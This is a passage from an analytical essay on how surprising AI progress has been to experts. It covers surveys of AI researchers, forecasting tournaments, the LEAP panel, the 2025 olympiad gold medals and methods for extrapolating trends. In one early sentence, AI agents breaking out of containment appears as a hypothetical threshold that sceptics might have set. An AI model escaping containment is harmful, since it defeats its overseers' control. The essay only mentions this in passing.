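An expert can also deny having been surprised. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) complained about this in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* on 15 September 2026, a week after the news that an AI system had apparently solved the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. He described a "shell game" in which people say that of course AI can do the latest thing and that nobody ever denied it, although they had denied it themselves. They then name another feat that would really change their minds, and do the same again when AI achieves it.

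The Nixon experiment makes the complaint plausible, since students misremembered their own probabilities within months, probably in good faith. But Aaronson names none of these people and quotes nothing they wrote earlier. He proposes imagining the news sent back twenty years and asking what he would have made of it, but this test also relies on memory. He says that even his most sceptical colleagues in 2006 would have agreed that it was time to panic once AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved a problem of this rank. Perhaps they would have, but this is a conjecture about what people would have said, as is the phrase "decades before many people in the field would have predicted".

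Aaronson also says that he was wrong himself, and readers can check this against *The Singularity Is Far*, a post he published on the same blog in September 2008. The post shows which side he was on, but it doesn't give a probability for any particular feat, so it can't show how surprised he should be by this one.

### The admissions of November 2026

Two months later, a number of experts announced that they had changed their minds in response to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing roughly twice as fast as before, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

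On 19 November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, for the website Defense One, that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. Readers can't judge the size of an error from an admission like the one in that title unless they also have the old forecast. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström (2026) wrote that he was coming to think enormous changes might happen "within months rather than years". His statement shows which way his view moved and roughly how far, but it gives no probability before or after.

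An admission of error is easier to believe than a claim of foresight, because people seldom invent a mistake to look good. That is a reason to believe that the speaker has changed her mind, but it doesn't make her memory of the old view more accurate.

Benjamin Todd (2026) did better in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In October 2026 he reviewed figures he had published in March 2025 for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if the trend continued, and found them too low. He chose to review his own article, and might not have done so if the figures had proved accurate or embarrassingly wrong, but anyone who disagrees with his assessment can check the original. Brundage similarly reviewed forecasts he had posted in April 2016 of how well AI would play Atari video games.

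Dated records can also change how an admission reads. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, the main author of a scenario called AI 2027, as saying that the intelligence explosion (a runaway process in which AI improves AI) seemed set for 2027 "after all". His April 2025 scenario had already given that date, although the quotation alone sounds as if events had overtaken his forecast. He said that even in April 2025 he had personally expected it later than 2027. According to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, he said around the end of 2025 that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his forecast was now about 2030. In November 2026, then, he had moved his forecast earlier again, back to the scenario's date. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh.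 Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) puts his group's latest revision at five months, which is less than the tone of the quotation suggests.

Kokotajlo and Häggström were revising forecasts of things that hadn't happened. The only actual result was METR's estimate of the speed-up, which can be compared only roughly with an earlier forecast. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the AI-safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The top of that range meets the bottom of METR's, but it isn't clear that the two measure the same quantity. Mowshowitz wasn't surprised by METR's report, but he was surprised that others were, because Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier.

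He also thought that people had overdone it. thezvi, in *AI #194*, attributed part of the movement to people making changes they should have made earlier, which is the slow adjustment that Nordhaus found in economic forecasters. If he's right, some of the shock in November was a delayed reaction to news from the summer. The admissions are also weaker evidence together than separate observations would be, because many of these people were reacting to the same report and couldn't see most of its evidence. Mother Jones describes their circle as small, and two of the three people it quotes at the top of its article are married to each other.

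Forecasts that predicted faster progress than occurred attracted less attention. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compared influential dated forecasts with figures from inside OpenAI on the length of the real research tasks that its systems complete at least 80% of the time. Between June and October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than either the AI 2027 scenario or an extension of METR's benchmark trend implied.

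## Surveys of AI researchers

The largest dated record of what AI researchers expected is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, has run it four times, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. Respondents answered before the results came in, so hindsight can't have affected their answers. But their answers depend a good deal on the wording of the questions.

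### The people and the questions

Grace treats anyone who has published at a leading machine-learning venue as an expert. She invited authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2016 and 2022, and has invited authors from six venues since 2023. Her team writes to every author whose address it can find. It keeps the invitation vague (in 2023 the topic was "the future of AI progress") and pays people to answer, so that the survey doesn't attract only those with strong views.

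The response rate has fallen from 21% in 2016 to 17%, 15% and then 10%. For the 2024 round, the Hungarian news site Portfolio reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 replies, of which the team kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that such rates are normal, and cites an analysis that puts the expected rate at about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

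Whether the missing answers would have been earlier or later matters more. In 2023, people who had taken their first degree in Asia replied less often than others and expected human-level AI sooner, so a complete sample would probably have given somewhat earlier dates. The survey probably also includes too few staff from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. When a newspaper writes that a result surprised "experts", the people whose work was closest to it are among the most likely to be missing from the survey.

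In 2016 Grace asked about 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, beating people at the video game Angry Birds and writing a bestseller. By 2023 there were 39, according to TIME's *Katja Grace*. Respondents say when each task will be "feasible", which means that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. They therefore don't have to guess how much effort laboratories will actually make, a guess that complicated Coulom's forecast for Go. This definition also makes their answers harder to check, because a task that no laboratory has attempted may still be feasible.

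Respondents receive one of two question forms at random. Some estimate how many years it will take for a task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others estimate how likely the task is to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. If people had settled views, the two forms would produce matching answers.

### Scoring the 2016 round

Patrick Levermore (2023), writing for the research group Rethink Priorities, checked the 2016 forecasts in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. He subtracted a year to allow for the meaning of "feasible" and compared what laboratories had publicly achieved with what the experts had expected within five and a half years. He added up the experts' probabilities by eye and estimated that they had expected about 9 of the 32 tasks to be done by then. He counted 10 as done, with a 90% range of 7 to 15.

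Levermore also gave the experts a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and what happened (1 if the task was done, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast scores 0.81 if the task gets done and 0.01 if it doesn't, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. He then asked how the experts would have done if all their predicted waiting times had been longer or shorter. Multiplying them by 1.5, for example, turns ten years into fifteen.

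Two versions of his page are online, with slightly different scores.

| Forecasts | Current version | Older version |
|---|---|---|
| As the experts gave them | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 1.2 times later | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 times later | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 | 0.26 |

(For some of the shifts by 1.5, the summaries at the top of the two pages differ from these figures by 0.01 or so.)

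The page with 0.21 is the current one. The older text, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, remains on the AI Impacts blog. After readers objected, Levermore changed two verdicts. He no longer counted AI as having beaten the best players at the video game StarCraft, but now counted it as able to explain its moves in games, so the total stayed at ten. The StarCraft change didn't affect the score, because the experts had given that milestone a 50% chance, which adds a penalty of 0.25 whether or not it is met. They had given explaining moves only a 10% chance, so that change alone raised the score by 0.025.

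One disputed task can change the score by about as much as the two versions differ. Levermore held that AI could not yet write a high-school history essay that would earn high marks, and others disagreed. Counting the essay as done raises the score to 0.24, barely better than predicting 50% every time.

The shifts are also a rough test, because Levermore rounded each forecast down to the last probability the experts had stated instead of fitting a curve. Five of the seven tasks at 50% had a median of five or five and a half years, so making everything 1.2 times later drops all five to 10% at once. He thinks the rounding made the experts' score about 5 to 10% worse than it should be. Still, the forecasts did worse when he moved them in either direction, which is some evidence that in 2016 the experts weren't badly wrong about the overall pace.

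The researchers were less good at predicting which tasks would come first. AI had achieved four of the eight tasks they had given at least a 50% chance, and six of the other 24. If the ten successes had been spread across the tasks at random, a split at least this favourable would occur nearly one time in five. Someone who knew nothing about the individual tasks and gave each a 29% chance, for the same expected total of about nine, would have scored 0.22.

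Levermore credited the forecasts with more skill because they scored 0.31 when he shuffled them among the tasks. But he shuffled them only once, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. He is cautious in other respects, noting that laboratories may have done more in private than they disclosed and that accuracy over five years may be weak evidence of accuracy over forty.

### ChatGPT, seen from 2016 and from 2022

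When OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, journalists called it shocking and mind-blowing. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander used the 2016 survey to check whether AI researchers should have been shocked too. Its respondents had predicted 2023 for the high-school essay, which he graded as exactly right. They had given AI a 10% chance of producing good answers to open-ended questions within five years and a 50% chance within ten. ChatGPT came after a little more than six years, so its arrival percentile on that task was between 10% and 50%, an ordinary result with 1 to 3.3 bits of surprise.

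ChatGPT looks far more surprising when judged against the 2022 survey, for which Grace finished collecting answers about three months before the chatbot's release. Alexander reports that ChatGPT met five milestones that were still unmet during the survey, and that the median respondent had expected them to take between four and ten years. The forecast for the high-school essay had moved later, to 2025. Respondents also gave future dates for some milestones that had already been met. They expected a program good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, but the judges accepted a program's 2019 victory over professional players as meeting that standard.

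Perhaps respondents thought a question about something already done was a trick, or assumed they had misunderstood it. That can't explain their answers about the five tasks that had not yet been done.

Alexander counts nine milestones from the 2022 round that came early and none that came late. The count is less damning than it looks. The earliest median year for any of the 32 tasks was 2024 and he was writing in 2023, so no task could have been late yet. (His verdicts also vary. He marks transcribing speech and building a 3D scene from video as achieved when he grades the 2016 round, but not when he grades the 2022 round.)

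A better measure is that the experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening by the time they did. But these aren't eight separate pieces of evidence, because some had happened before the survey and a single system accounts for most of the rest.

Alexander suspects that the later panel did so much worse because many respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard but solvable problem, whatever the year. If respondents say "about six years" in both 2016 and 2022, and the milestone is reached in 2023, the first forecast is off by about one year and the second by about five. In the six years between the two rounds, the median forecast for a typical task moved three years later, about halfway between keeping the same date and keeping the same number of years away. Few people took part in both rounds, so this mostly describes a habit of the field rather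 than individuals postponing their own forecasts.

If he is right, the good score for 2016 was partly luck. The case also complicates the usual preference for the newest forecast, because the older one was closer.

### Decades between two wordings

Grace asks about human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents estimate when unaided machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimate when machines could be built to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. In every round, the date for occupations has been much later, even though occupations are made up of tasks and their date should, if anything, be earlier.

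| Round | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The first row comes from Alexander and the last from Portfolio. The two middle rows combine Grace (2022) with *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 round. That paper gives a 2022 date for tasks that is one year later than the date in Grace (2022).

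On the 2024 answers, a machine that met both definitions in 2042 would be on time by the first wording and 56 years early by the second. Different people answered the two questions, as *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes, so the gap doesn't show that any respondent was inconsistent. But Grace assigned the questions at random, so differences in the two groups' views are unlikely to explain it. The occupation question follows a list of particular jobs, which may remind people of what is hard to automate. According to Portfolio, the researchers themselves aren't sure why the gap is so large.

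The predicted date also depends on how the answers are combined. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that in 2016 the median respondent gave 100 years for full automation, or 2116. The curve that combined all the answers reached 50% only in 2138.

The choice between asking for a year and asking for a probability matters less. In 2016, respondents asked when there would be a 50% chance that a machine could write a top-forty song said in ten years. Those asked for the probability that a machine could do it within ten years said 27.5%. If a machine had managed it exactly ten years later, the surprise would have been 1 bit under the year form and 1.9 bits under the probability form, neither of which is remarkable. Grace's team found that the probability form consistently produces later forecasts. Levermore looked at ten of the tasks and found later forecasts in five, no difference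 in three and earlier forecasts in two.

### Answers from December 2024

Grace posted first results from the 2022 round in summer 2022, and results from the October 2023 round in January 2024. Her team collected answers for the 2024 round in December 2024 but didn't publish them until September 2026, 21 months later.

The answers are still a sound record of what researchers expected at the end of 2024, but they can't show whether a result from September 2026 surprised anyone when it came out.

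Researchers' views may have changed a lot in the meantime. The date by which they expected AI to be able to do every task moved five years earlier between the 2023 and 2024 rounds, which were 14 months apart. At that rate, it would have reached the mid-2030s by the time the survey appeared. This is a crude extrapolation from two different samples, but it shows how misleading it could be to report in September 2026 that researchers "expect" 2042.

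Reports also cause confusion when they give the number of years remaining instead of a date. Portfolio writes that the horizon shrank from 45 years to 18 in eight years. Of that 27-year drop, eight years are the time that passed between the surveys, so the forecast date moved 19 years earlier. In 2022, Grace described the forecast as about eight years shorter than in 2016, but the date had moved only two years earlier.

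### What the answers can be used for

Surveys are good for testing broad claims about what experts thought. For example, the 2016 answers are enough to disprove the claim that no AI researcher expected machines to write essays by 2023.

The survey is much weaker at measuring how surprising an early result was. The lowest probability in the year form is 10%, so if a result arrives before the 10% date, as with Ben's forecast, the answers don't show how far below 10% the respondents' probability was. The probability form starts at ten years and gives no figure for a result that comes sooner. A median alone is even less informative. One example is the 27 years that respondents in 2023 gave for long-standing unsolved mathematical problems, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*.

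Most respondents also spend little time on these questions. The whole survey takes about 15 minutes, and many respondents work in fields like computer vision and may never have thought about when a machine will write a hit song. AI Impacts itself sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and advises readers to treat them as rough estimates.

Nobody seems to have scored the 2023 or 2024 rounds the way Levermore scored the first. He had to leave out the ten-year probabilities from 2016 because they were not yet due, but they came due in the summer of 2026 and can now be checked.

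## Forecasting tournaments and standing panels

The organisers of a forecasting tournament reward people for being right, whereas AI Impacts pays people for answering its survey, whatever they answer. Tournament organisers therefore have to write resolution criteria strict enough to settle disputes about who was right. They also tend to ask for a range of outcomes, such as five percentiles instead of one median year, and they publish scores once the results are known.

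Rewards for accuracy give forecasters a reason to say what they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 10% chance, and the organisers use the Brier score. If she says 10%, her expected penalty is 0.09. It rises to 0.10 if she says 0% to look hard-headed, and to 0.13 if she says 30% to look bold.

Forecasters have much less incentive to distinguish one small probability from another. Someone who believes an event has an 8.6% chance but reports 2.3% adds only 0.004 to her expected penalty. Tournament forecasts are therefore good evidence that people thought an event unlikely, but poorer evidence of how unlikely, and a surprise measured in bits depends heavily on the exact probability.

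### The contest of 2021

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind. He asked superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier tournaments, to predict the best AI scores by June 2022 on two tests, MMLU and MATH. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects, and MATH has problems from high-school mathematics competitions.

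Ajeya Cotra, an AI-safety researcher and grantmaker, reviewed the outcome in 2023 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The superforecasters expected the best MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57%, but it reached 68%. They expected the best MATH score to rise from about 7% to about 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but it reached 50%.

Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH had been even lower. In mid-2022 he forecast MATH and MMLU results for July 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both near the middle of his range. Two results are too few to show that he had become calibrated, but his forecasts were no longer far too low.

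### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute organised it and recruited 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts. They argued with one another and revised their answers over four stages. Some of the 172 questions were about the year 2100. Because those can't be scored for decades, the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other forecasters would say, which may also reward agreeing with the majority.

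Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The tournament's questions were geopolitical, so the title is weaker evidence of skill at forecasting AI than at forecasting geopolitics.

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the four AI results below came out as more of a surprise to the superforecasters than to the experts. (QuALITY tests whether a program can answer questions about long passages of text.)

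| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The three test figures are hard to interpret because the institute's summary describes them as probabilities of "the achieved outcomes", which could mean a score at least as high as the real one or a score within some band around it. Under the second reading, a forecaster who thought every score from 50 to 90 equally likely would give any five-point band in that range only 12.5%, even if the result landed exactly on her median. The figures are therefore safer for comparing the two groups than for calculating either group's surprise in bits. The three misses also aren't independent, because language models were improving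 on all three tests at once.

Both groups made the opposite mistake about energy. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. For plants that remove carbon dioxide from the air, the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million tonnes captured a year and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the plants captured 0.01 million. Someone who had looked only at those two questions would have concluded that forecasters were far too optimistic about new technology.

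Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. "No change" would have been a very poor forecast for MATH, so a method can do well on average over 38 questions and still forecast one subject badly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the group could beat "no change", but no evidence that it could beat the trend.

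The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But people's accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to how likely they thought the catastrophes were by 2100, so the experts' better record on AI tests is little reason to adopt their views about the far future.

The groups are smaller for individual questions. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that between 27 and 32 superforecasters forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by a given year that artificial general intelligence exists, and warns that its sample of AI experts is small. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he would do so by 2030 and the domain experts gave 9%, so in a few years the outcome will be another test of which group was closer.

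Cotra thought the next surprise would most likely come from a different forecast. Both groups had predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost around $100–180 million, while she expected one to cost more than $1 billion by 2025. A reader who checked the details commented on her Planned Obsolescence review that the experts had started much higher and lowered their forecast after the discussions, while the superforecasters had raised theirs only a little. If Cotra was right about the spending, the discussions made the experts' forecast worse.

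### The olympiad gold medal

The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for high-school students. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of its six problems, just enough for gold. Willison (2025) reports in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* that OpenAI said its model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. The contest's coordinators graded Google's answers.

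This result is unusually useful for studying surprise because several people had forecast it at different times. Yudkowsky discussed it in November 2021 with Paul Christiano, another AI-safety researcher, and early in 2022 Christiano described their disagreement in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Christiano put the probability of an AI winning gold at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. If Yudkowsky won, Christiano would concede him one bit of credibility, which is the right amount for an event that one forecaster thought twice as likely as the other did.

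Christiano also said beforehand that a win might raise his probability of transformative AI (roughly, AI with an effect like the Industrial Revolution's) by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. That doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3, which is also one bit. Readers can check whether he overreacted in 2025 by comparing what he said then with this figure.

The terms required the AI to be built before the contest and to work within its time limits. The play-money market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?* would pay out if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Its traders still argued about whether a gold on the 2024 problems would count if the model was built after that contest.

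Before July 2025, the price in the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?* rose by about 20 points in response to a report, later retracted, that DeepMind's systems had reached silver-medal level, and by about 30 when DeepMind announced a silver. A copy of the market page from 12 July 2025, three days before the contest, shows 45%, though the price may be somewhat older than the copy.

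| When | Forecaster | Chance of gold by 2025 | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | Christiano | Under 8% | Over 3.6 bits |
| Early 2022 | Yudkowsky | Over 16% | Under 2.6 bits |
| By October 2022 | Superforecasters | 2.3% | 5.4 bits |
| By October 2022 | Domain experts | 8.6% | 3.5 bits |
| By 12 July 2025 | Market | 45% | 1.2 bits |

The superforecasters of 2022 thought the gold medal about as likely as five or six heads in a row. By the week of the contest, traders thought it only slightly less likely than a single head. Only the 2022 forecasts support a claim that the result came much earlier than skilled people had expected, though a newspaper could have used either figure.

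Other forecasters that summer also thought a gold medal was plausible. In early July, a question listed beside Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize be won?* (2023) had a forecast date of 10 January 2026 for the first gold by a publicly available language model. The public availability requirement made this a stricter condition, which OpenAI's experimental model didn't meet. Another forecaster gave DeepMind's specialised theorem-proving system AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, with almost all of that probability coming from scenarios in which the contest had few hard combinatorics problems.

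General language models won the medals, and some observers found the models' generality more surprising than the medals themselves. OpenAI stressed that it had not used a narrow method designed for the task. The bet and the market covered general and specialised models alike, so their figures don't measure how surprising the method was.

The medal also depended on which problems the organisers chose. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* separated results that would generate hype from results that would reveal something new, and pointed out that AI was already performing at a high level. Afterwards, the research group's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. If one more problem had been that hard,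 the same two models might well have missed gold, and the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast would have looked reasonable for at least another year.

### A panel that answers every month

By the time of the olympiad, the tournament's forecasts were almost three years old. The Forecasting Research Institute had launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) a month earlier, in June 2025, to collect new forecasts every month for three years. A reader can therefore use a forecast made shortly before a result and see how the panel's expectations changed.

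Murphy and colleagues describe 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations, who answer alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The experts spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey, about three times as long as the AI Impacts survey takes, and write explanations of their answers. Twenty of the experts, or only 6%, work at five leading AI companies, whose staff the AI Impacts survey probably undercounts.

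For many quantities, such as a test score, panellists give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles. These show whether a result fell in the middle half of a panellist's range. But if a score lands above the 75th percentile, the forecast shows only that the panellist gave a score that high less than a 25% chance, which means more than 2 bits of surprise. As with Ben's forecast, any more exact figure depends on a curve that someone else fitted to the panellist's numbers.

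The experts also disagree a lot. About half of the variation in their forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty, and the other half from differences between experts. A quarter of them put the probability above 81% that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter put it below 30%.

### Two figures of 23%

One of the panel's questions described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI and asked about which scenario would best match the world by the end of 2030. In the version first released in November 2025, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. A reader noticed that the question had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030, not how likely each scenario was.

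An answer's share of a vote is different from its chance of winning. Suppose an expert is certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" and 70% will choose "moderate". She forecasts a 30% share for "rapid", although she thinks it has no chance of being the most popular answer. Another expert could forecast the same share while being very unsure how the vote would go, so the forecasts don't reveal what probability either expert gave to "rapid" winning.

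The institute corrected the wording after the criticism. Its report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. Copies of the first version are still online, so if progress is rapid, someone may well quote the old sentence to show that experts gave that outcome less than a one-in-four chance.

Another 23% in the paper is easy to misread in the same way. The paper reports that 23% of experts expected AI to "saturate" FrontierMath by 2030, meaning to score at least 90%. The problems in this test resemble ones that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. The 23% is the share of experts whose *median* forecast of the score was 90% or higher. An expert with a median of 80% might have given saturation a 40% chance, but she isn't counted in the 23%.

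### Forecasts and outcomes

Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025. In his October 2026 review, he checked his forecasts, which he calls rushed, and those of other panellists against what had happened since.

| Measure | Other forecasts | Todd's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 75% by 2030 (median expert) | 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
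| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Mostly well below his | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | About 3 hours by end of 2026 | 6 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue | $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $225 billion for frontier AI by end of 2026 | $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026 |

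LiveCodeBench Pro is a test of competitive programming. METR's 80% time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

Forecasters most clearly underestimated progress on FrontierMath. By September 2026 the best score was 94%, 19 points above the median expert's forecast for 2030. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but the score passed his forecast for the end of 2026 a year early. He describes AI as more than three years ahead of his forecasts, which slightly overstates the lead, since the best score is still below the 97% he predicted for 2030.

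Todd counts three of his five panel forecasts as within his range and two, FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, as much too slow. That tally could change, because his forecasts for the time horizon and revenue ran to the end of 2026, more than two months after he wrote. As with Alexander's count of early milestones, a review before the deadline can reveal only the forecasts that were too slow. The revenue forecast, which Todd thinks may have been too optimistic, could still turn out to be too fast.

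His fifth forecast concerned the share of work done with AI's help. Most forecasters expected 4% by the end of 2025, and the outcome was 5.7%, but the forecasters had been given a wrong starting point. Murphy and colleagues say that they had shown panellists a figure of 2% for November 2024, taken from an early version of a study. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the measures are comparable, panellists underestimated the share but overestimated its growth, because they expected it to double and it grew by about 40%.

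Todd and most forecasters correctly expected that AI wouldn't have large effects on GDP or employment by now. These forecasts get less attention because people rarely report that unemployment hasn't jumped. Calling the panel too cautious is also too simple, since its members could be badly wrong about AI's test scores but right about how little the economy would change.

A separate set of forecasts for 2025 did better than the panel's. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast was about right for FrontierMath and for RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. It was fairly close on two other tests and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Epoch AI guessed from some respondents' explanations that they had neglected the existing trend and overestimated how reluctant companies would be to report high scores.

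Superforecasters aren't always the most sceptical group. The panel also forecast when AI would beat a 2024 group of superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. The institute has since published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The forecasts remain open because parity isn't a win, but the superforecasters seem to have been closest.

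Todd found company leaders slightly too optimistic. He suggests that readers could have done well by assuming that anything the leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen months. Even the fast-moving AI 2027 scenario had the largest AI company earning only $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Naam had found the same scenario too fast on another measure, the length of real research tasks.

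He gives two reasons for his own misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He had also underestimated gains at low scores. When a test is still very hard for AI, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it as comparable to a rise from 10% to 12%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate after that.

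Cotra had warned in 2023 that more surprises were coming, but some of her own forecasts for 2026 were still too cautious. She made them in mid-January, and by early March her figure for METR's 50% time horizon on software tasks already looked too low, as she reports in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). That summer, after AI systems had proved dozens of obscure theorems, she decided she had also been wrong to predict that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. When she went back to score that forecast, she found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

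## Trend lines and models as the baseline

A result can be early even if nobody forecast it. If a field's records go back far enough, anyone can extend the earlier trend to the date of the result and measure how far the result is from it. This method avoids faulty memories and vague interviews, and it did at least as well as individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament. But whoever extends the trend has to choose what to measure, which scale to use and which year to start from, and any of these choices can turn an early result into an ordinary one.

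### A jump measured in years

AI Impacts worked out a procedure for this while searching the history of technology for sudden leaps, which it calls discontinuities. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the steps, which come down to four:

1. Choose a metric, such as the amount of cotton one worker can clean in a day.
2. Collect the record values, meaning the best figure known at each date.
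3. Calculate the earlier rate of progress, which is the average yearly gain between the first and last records in the trend before the new result.
4. Work out how far the new record is above the trend, and divide that by the earlier yearly rate. The answer is the size of the jump in years.

AI Impacts ignores jumps of less than ten years and calls those of a century or more "large".

Suppose the longest flight by a battery-powered drone was 10 minutes in 2000, 20 in 2010 and 40 in 2020, and in 2022 a new drone stays up for 80. The record grew by 30 minutes in the 20 years to 2020, or 1.5 minutes a year, so extending that trend in a straight line gives 43 minutes for 2022. The new drone beats that by 37 minutes, which is about 25 years of progress at the earlier rate.

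On a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling makes a straight line, the same flight looks much less remarkable. The record had been doubling every ten years, so at that rate going from 40 minutes to 80 would take ten years. The drone did it in two, which makes it eight years early, and AI Impacts would no longer count it.

Doubling fits these records better, since a straight line from 2000 to 2020 would put the 2010 record at 25 minutes. But real records are rarely this tidy, and three data points are very few for choosing a curve.

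For a quantity that shrinks, the logarithmic scale has the opposite effect. Suppose a program's error rate was 40% in 2000, 20% in 2010 and 10% in 2020, then fell to 2.5% in 2022. On a linear scale, the rate had been falling by an average of 1.5 percentage points a year, so the last drop would be expected to take five years and came three years early. On a logarithmic scale, the rate had been halving every ten years, so the same drop would be expected to take twenty years and came eighteen years early.

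The steamship Great Eastern, which first sailed in the late 1850s, shows how much the choice of curve can matter with real data. For its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), AI Impacts had no long record of ship sizes in general, so it used the Royal Navy's largest warships as a stand-in. It found that the Great Eastern was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the warships' sizes more closely followed a hyperbola, a curve that steepens until it reaches infinity at a fixed date. On that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years ahead, depending on how size is measured.

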